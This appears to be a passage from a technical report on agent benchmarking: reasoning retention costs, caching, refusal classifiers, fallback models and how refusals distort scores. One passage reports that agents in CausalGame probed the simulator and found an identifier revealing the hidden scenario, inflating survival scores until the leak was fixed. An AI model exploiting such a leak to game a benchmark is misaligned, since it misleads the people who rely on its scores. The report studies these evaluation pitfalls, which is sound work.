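An example in dollars shows how little extra thinking it takes. An agent has a 16,000-token task description in the cache. It has just written 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token action, and received a 500-token result. On the next call it writes another 100-token action. The layout and prices come from *Think or Remember*. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the researchers paid $0.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.08 for cached input and $1.60 for output. The table gives the cost of 1,000 such calls.

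| What happens on the next call | Server caches what the model wrote | Server caches only the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning kept | $1.81 | $2.48 |
| Reasoning dropped, and the agent writes no more than before | $1.68 | $1.68 |
| Reasoning dropped, and the agent writes 500 extra tokens to work out its plan again | $2.48 | $2.48 |

In the first column, dropping the reasoning saves 13 cents per 1,000 calls, the price of only 80 extra output tokens per call. That saving disappears if the agent needs more than a few sentences to recover its plan. Leaving out the 2,000 cached tokens saves the price of another 100 output tokens on each later call, so the agent needs several calls without any repeated thinking to offset the price of one 500-token plan. In the second column, the server also has to process the kept reasoning again at full price, so dropping it saves more, and the break-even point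 is 500 tokens.

In the live runs, too, the relative cost of Drop depended on how the server cached. The Qwen3-8B runs on ScienceWorld cost 1.74 times as much under Drop if the server reused everything it could, about the same if it cached only prompts, and 0.34 times as much if it had no cache. A developer therefore can't tell from token counts alone which policy is cheaper.

Keeping only the latest few blocks of reasoning is a popular compromise, but it was the most expensive option in one comparison. The researchers recalculated the cost of 132 recorded runs as if the scaffold had kept the latest five blocks. The prompts became just 1.6% shorter, but the runs cost about four times as much, because each new step removed an old block and invalidated the cache after it. Deleting every block immediately cost within 2% of keeping them all. A scaffold that clears old reasoning should therefore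 probably do it in large batches.

### Adding written thoughts to a model that already reasons

*Think or Remember* also includes a rare test of adding written text to native reasoning. In two runs on ScienceWorld, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to write a visible note of up to 40 words before each action. The notes stayed in the history whether or not the reasoning did. Computation figures are typical values relative to Keep without notes.

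| Condition | First run: solved of 73 | Cost | Second run: solved of 81 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning kept | 15 | 1.0 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning kept, with notes | 13 | 4.7 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Reasoning dropped | 8 | 1.7 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning dropped, with notes | 11 | 3.3 | 14 | 3.5 |

When the agent still had its earlier reasoning, the notes did not help in either run and made the work about five times as expensive. When the reasoning was gone, the agent with notes solved three more tasks in each run. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the test covered only one small model on one game. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a written note mainly replaces missing reasoning and adds little to reasoning the model can still see. This supports leaving the thought implicit in an ordinary loop and writing notes when the reasoning is about to disappear, such as before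 a handover to another model.

In the experiment where agents kept written thoughts after losing their native reasoning, Qwen3.7-Plus worked through series of programming and data tasks. The model was prompted to write a visible "THOUGHT" before each action and could edit its own history. When its native reasoning was removed (Drop), about three-quarters of all requests still contained earlier written thoughts. The agent passed 22 of 26 tasks under Drop and 24 when the reasoning was retained (Keep). Dropping the native reasoning nearly doubled the bill in one of three groups of tasks, cut it by more than half in another and raised it by 8% in the third.

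The experiment can't show that the written thoughts made up for what the agent had lost, because no condition removed the written thoughts as well, and the researchers ran each series only once per condition. A different scaffold, which summarised the history automatically, also did about equally well in both conditions, passing 21 of the same 26 tasks with native reasoning and 22 without.

The requests from that experiment show how much the two layers can overlap. In its written thought at the start of a task about server logs, the model planned to look at the questions file and a sample of the access log to understand the job. In its native reasoning for the same step, it planned to look at the input files to understand the job.

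## Comparing agents whose reasoning is hidden or filtered

Most of the experiments on written and retained thoughts changed one thing about an agent and kept the model the same. Benchmarks usually do the reverse, keeping the scaffold and changing the model so that readers can attribute a difference in score to the model. This is valid only if the scaffold works the same way with every model, which may no longer be true of a scaffold that prompts for written thoughts.

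A prompt that requires a line of reasoning before every action can affect models differently, so their scores may not be directly comparable even when a results table lists them in the same column. A model with no native reasoning can reason in words only on that line. A model that has already reasoned in a hidden channel may use the line to repeat that reasoning. If a model has a reasoning-extraction classifier, as Claude Fable 5.1 does, the API may refuse the request, and the score then depends partly on how the classifier reacts to the prompt.

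### What recent evaluations ask models to write

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum et al., 2026) tests models on a cooperative video game about defusing bombs. One agent sees the bomb and the other has the manual, so they have to talk. The prompt instructs each agent to "Provide your reasoning first, followed by your chosen command". The paper gives two reasons for this order. Only text that comes before an action can influence it, and the written thoughts serve as working memory because the scaffold keeps images from only the two latest turns.

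The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and effectively disabled native reasoning on all of them. In early trials, models often used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about a minute while the bomb's timer ran. Locally run open models also have no equivalent of the reasoning budgets that APIs offer, so disabling native reasoning made the models easier to compare. Each agent instead had 1,000 tokens per turn for its thought and action together.

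These are good reasons to turn native reasoning off, but doing so limits what the scores mean. GPTNT also has a turn-based version in which the clock stops while a model writes, and Parekh and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what a pair can do without time pressure. The best model, Sonnet 4.6, defused 39.1% of the simplest bombs in this version. Native reasoning would have used no time on the clock and might have raised that score, so 39.1% is an upper bound only for models that have to work without it.

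Running GPTNT on Fable 5.1 would require changing the set-up, because developers can't switch off that model's native reasoning. The API might also refuse the prompt because it asks for a reasoning section before the answer. GPTNT's scaffold replaces any reply without a usable action with a "do nothing" move, and in the turn-based version each such move by the agent at the bomb takes three seconds off the clock. If the API refused every request, a five-minute bomb would go off after 100 of these moves and the results would show a timeout. Timeouts were common for every model in this version, so researchers would have little reason to investigate. The fix could be small, though, because the scaffold accepts an action without a thought and only sends the model a warning.

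The prompt in *DeReAct* is stricter: "You MUST respond with exactly ONE Thought and ONE Action per response." DeReAct adds two components to a ReAct agent, one that can block an action before it runs and one that keeps a record of verified facts and decides whether the task is finished. The researchers used the same prompt with and without these components so that any difference in results would come from them. This design is sound for comparing two scaffolds on one model but less helpful for comparing models. The description of the set-up gives the temperature, step limit and history length but no setting for native reasoning.

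Neither evaluation can show how often current Claude models would refuse its prompt, because neither used a model on Anthropic's list of those that return classifier refusals. GPTNT used Sonnet 4.6, and DeReAct used Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a different kind of writing, a short final report explaining the agent's solution. The agent designs drones and must work out why some survive their missions, but it sees only the survivors. In one scenario, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect, so the survivors tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that concludes from the damage that the antenna is weak will strengthen it and lose more drones. The agent can test up to 200 drones in ten batches before submitting a final design.

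Agents have to explain their designs in a report because they can find a good design by trial and error. The best of 30 models kept 68.0% of its drones alive, compared with an achievable 78% to 85%, but only 5% to 7% of all sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Asking a model to explain a finished design from the evidence is close to what Anthropic allows, and a model whose reasoning is hidden can still do it. The report doesn't show the grader whether the explanation matches the model's actual reasoning, but every model has to produce the same kind of text.

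### What the graders can read

Some evaluations grade the whole trajectory, which is a problem when part of it is encrypted. *DeReAct* used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge whether complete runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, had evidence supporting the answer, used the required sources and contained an admission of guessing. Opus 4.5 runs contained such an admission 21.0% of the time with plain ReAct and 15.1% with DeReAct.

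If someone repeated this on an implicit-thought scaffold, the agent might still think "I can't confirm this, so I'll guess", but that sentence would be inside an encrypted block. The rate of admitted guessing would probably fall sharply even if the agent guessed just as often. The question about evidence should be less affected, because the judge can answer most of it from the tool results.

Missing runs can also distort these comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, the judge assessed 1,462 of Opus 4.5's 1,467 runs but only 1,298 of Sonnet 4.5's, mainly because Sonnet more often finished without changing any code. The researchers think, plausibly, that this difference is unrelated to how carefully the agents worked. But a refused run would probably also end without a code change and drop out of the sample unnoticed.

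### Three scores from one set of results

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 56, another 20 end in refusals, and the remaining 24 are ordinary failures. The evaluator sends the refused tasks to a fallback model, which solves eight.

| How the evaluator treats refusals | Calculation | Score | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 56 / 100 | 56% | How much of this work would the model finish with this prompt and no fallback? |
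| As exclusions | 56 / 80 | 70% | How well does the model do on tasks that the classifier lets through? |
| As tasks for the fallback | (56 + 8) / 100 | 64% | How much would the two models finish between them? |

None of the three figures measures the model's ability on all 100 tasks. Without the refusals, the model could have scored anywhere from 56%, if it solved none of the refused tasks, to 76%, if it solved all of them. The 70% is a good estimate only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others. That is doubtful when a cyber classifier causes the refusals, because it may well block the hardest security tasks.

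The choice can also change a ranking. Suppose a second model solves 62 of the 100 tasks and gets no refusals. Its 62% beats the first model's 56% but loses to its 64% and 70%. The comparison with 70% is unfair because the two scores cover different sets of tasks. If the second model solved 60 of the 80 tasks that the first could attempt, it scored 75% on those tasks, compared with the first model's 70%.

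Excluding tasks is safe only when the same tasks are excluded for every agent. *DeReAct* met this condition when it removed 11 SWE-bench tasks from the results for every version of the agent. Those tasks had failed in every run because their software environments were unavailable. Refusals usually differ between models, so an evaluator who excludes refused tasks should also report each model's score on the tasks that all the models could attempt.

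If the refusals are for reasoning extraction, the evaluator may not get the 64% score. Anthropic recommends no fallback for that category, so under the default setting all 20 refusals stand and the third score is also 56%. To have the refused tasks retried, the evaluator would have to name a fallback model or write the retry code. Rewording the prompt and rerunning all 100 tasks would usually be better, since the words that caused the refusals are probably in instructions that every task shares. The original 56% would still matter to a developer who has to use that exact prompt.

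Even rare refusals matter in long tasks. If each request has a 1% chance of refusal and a task takes 50 requests, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This assumes the requests are independent, which they probably aren't, because text that triggers one refusal stays in the history. Evaluators should report refusal rates both per request and per task.

### When another model finishes the run

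With fallback on, a single refusal can move most of a run to another model. If an agent on Fable 5.1 gets a refusal on the third of 30 turns, sticky routing could send that turn and all later ones to the fallback model, which would then do 28 of the 30. If the agent succeeds, a careless evaluator would credit the result to Fable 5.1.

Only the third turn has a handover marker. On later turns, the usage record lists the fallback model but not the model the developer requested, according to Anthropic. An evaluator who counts markers would find one turn by the fallback model instead of 28.

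Sticky routing might affect separate attempts at the same task. Anthropic's server matches conversations by their text across an organisation, and benchmarks often start several attempts at a task with the same text. If the API refuses the first request of the first attempt, a second attempt soon afterwards could go directly to the fallback model. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't describe this case, but an evaluator can check the logs for it.

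Other technical choices also affect what a fallback does:

- **Streaming:** if a refusal comes partway through a streamed reply, the fallback model sees the text written so far and continues from it. Without streaming, it starts the reply again.
- **Batches:** the API does not offer server-side fallback for batches, and a batch item that requests it returns an error.
- **Load:** refusals stand when the fallback model is overloaded, so an evaluator who runs hundreds of tasks at once could get a lower score than one who runs them slowly.
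- **Subagents:** the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes, so each of those needs its own.

An evaluator measuring one model should turn off fallback to other models and count the refusals. If the goal is to learn what customers would experience, the evaluator should leave fallback on and name every model in the result.

### When reasoning disappears without an error

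Dropped reasoning is harder to notice than a refusal because the agent keeps working. On a Claude model, reasoning can be dropped when a scaffold is set to drop blocks that fail the prefix check, when it runs in a batch with the default setting, or when it switches to a model that can't read the earlier blocks.

According to Anthropic, if the scaffold sends a particular beta header, each API response includes a list called `input_transformations` that identifies every dropped block and gives a reason. `prefix_binding_mismatch` means that something earlier in the conversation changed, which in an evaluation usually indicates a bug in the scaffold. If the current model can't read the block, which is normal after a fallback, the reason is `model_binding_mismatch`. Without the header, the response doesn't list blocks dropped because of a change of model.

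Removing an agent's earlier reasoning can lower its score enough to change a ranking. In *Think or Remember*, small open models scored 9 to 23 percentage points lower on HotpotQA without it. The effect could be smaller on a stronger model such as Fable 5.1, but two models' benchmark scores would often differ by less than these losses.

DeReAct makes a fair comparison that could become unfair on a newer model. Its plain ReAct agent keeps the full history, while the full DeReAct agent keeps only the first five steps and the most recent ones. On Fable 5.1, in an account where the prefix check applies, the plain agent could return all its native reasoning, but removing the middle steps would invalidate the reasoning in DeReAct's recent steps. The experiment would compare a ReAct agent that has its earlier reasoning with a DeReAct agent that has lost most of it, and any difference in results might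 have nothing to do with DeReAct's two new components.

For this reason, evaluators should set the prefix check to return errors, including in batches, until the scaffold runs cleanly. If they later allow drops, they should report how many runs had them.

### One model, two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. It reported both results on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

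| Harness | What it does | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Gives every provider's models the same neutral set-up | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Uses context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The model was the same, so the extra 37.2 points came from the harness or from its interaction with the model. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the second score. ARC Prize treats the first score as the like-for-like comparison between models.

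Keeping its reasoning between steps may be part of why Astra did better, but nobody has attributed the gap to that alone. Context management can also include how an agent shortens old material and chooses what to carry forward. To separate these effects, ARC Prize or OpenAI would have to add the features to the Standard harness one at a time and run the benchmark after each addition.

### The same scaffold for everyone, or the best one for each?

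When every model runs in the same scaffold, outsiders can rerun it, and no company gains because its engineers spent longer on a custom version. Parekh and colleagues chose a minimal harness because a richer one would mix the model's abilities with those of the software around it.

More elaborate scaffolds can also raise a score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *CausalGame*, stronger agent frameworks kept more drones alive but did not improve causal understanding. Agents with tool access also examined the simulator and found an identifier that revealed the hidden scenario, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected trials. Chen and colleagues then fixed the leak.

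The argument for a model-specific scaffold is that the same prompt can affect models differently. Asking for written thoughts may help one model, waste another's tokens and lead a third to refuse. Switching off native reasoning for every model most disadvantages those trained to rely on it, and some models no longer allow it to be switched off. It also doesn't match how customers use models. A company choosing an agent wants to know what each model can do with the features its provider supports, and for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that may be closer to 99.9% than to 62.7%.

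But "best supported" is hard to define. A provider knows its own API better than any evaluator does, and can keep tuning its adapter until the score stops rising. A small developer or an open-weight model may have nobody to do this tuning. Comparing one company's tuned result with another's standard result would be worse than using either method consistently.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the task identical and adapt only the parts that handle reasoning. Every model gets the same task instructions, tools, information and limit on cost or time. The scaffold asks for a written thought only if the model has no native reasoning, and carries the history in the way the provider supports. Researchers who used two prompts for their search agents did something similar in 2025. The evaluator still has to make some choices, such as whether to limit tokens or dollars, but the differences between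 setups are few enough to publish in full.

Evaluators should report both kinds of score, as ARC Prize does, if they can afford to. The standard score is better for ranking models, and the adapted score is better for predicting what a well-built product can do. If they can afford only one, the compromise is probably the better choice for current models, because a model given exactly the same prompt as the others can fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

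### What an evaluation should record

Evaluators can manage most of these problems by saving the right information during the run, since much of it is impossible to recover later. The field names in this table are Anthropic's.

| What to record | Where to find it | Mistake that it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The model that answered each turn | The `model` field and usage record of every response | Crediting one model with another's work |
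| Each refusal, with its category and step | `stop_reason` and `stop_details`; the category can be null | Counting refusals as timeouts, empty answers or lack of ability |
| Dropped reasoning blocks and the reason | `input_transformations`, with the beta header | Blaming the model for a fault in the scaffold |
| Reasoning settings | The evaluator's configuration: native reasoning on or off, effort, token limits and how long old reasoning stays | Comparing a model that reasons with one that can't |
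| The kind of trace that graders saw | The grading set-up: written thoughts, readable reasoning, summaries, explanations or actions only | Treating a hidden admission as one the agent never made |
| Prompt differences between models | A published copy of each prompt, with the changes marked | Mistaking a better prompt for a better model |

After a fallback, the main token count in Anthropic's response covers only the attempt that produced the answer. The list of attempts covers the full cost, so an evaluator who adds up only the main counts will underestimate what the agent cost to run.

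Evaluators have less documentation for OpenAI's models, but they can still count replies that contain neither an action nor an answer, read a sample of them and report them separately from ordinary failures. With any provider, the results should show how many tasks the model solved, how many it failed, how many were refused and how many a fallback solved, so that readers can calculate the score they need.
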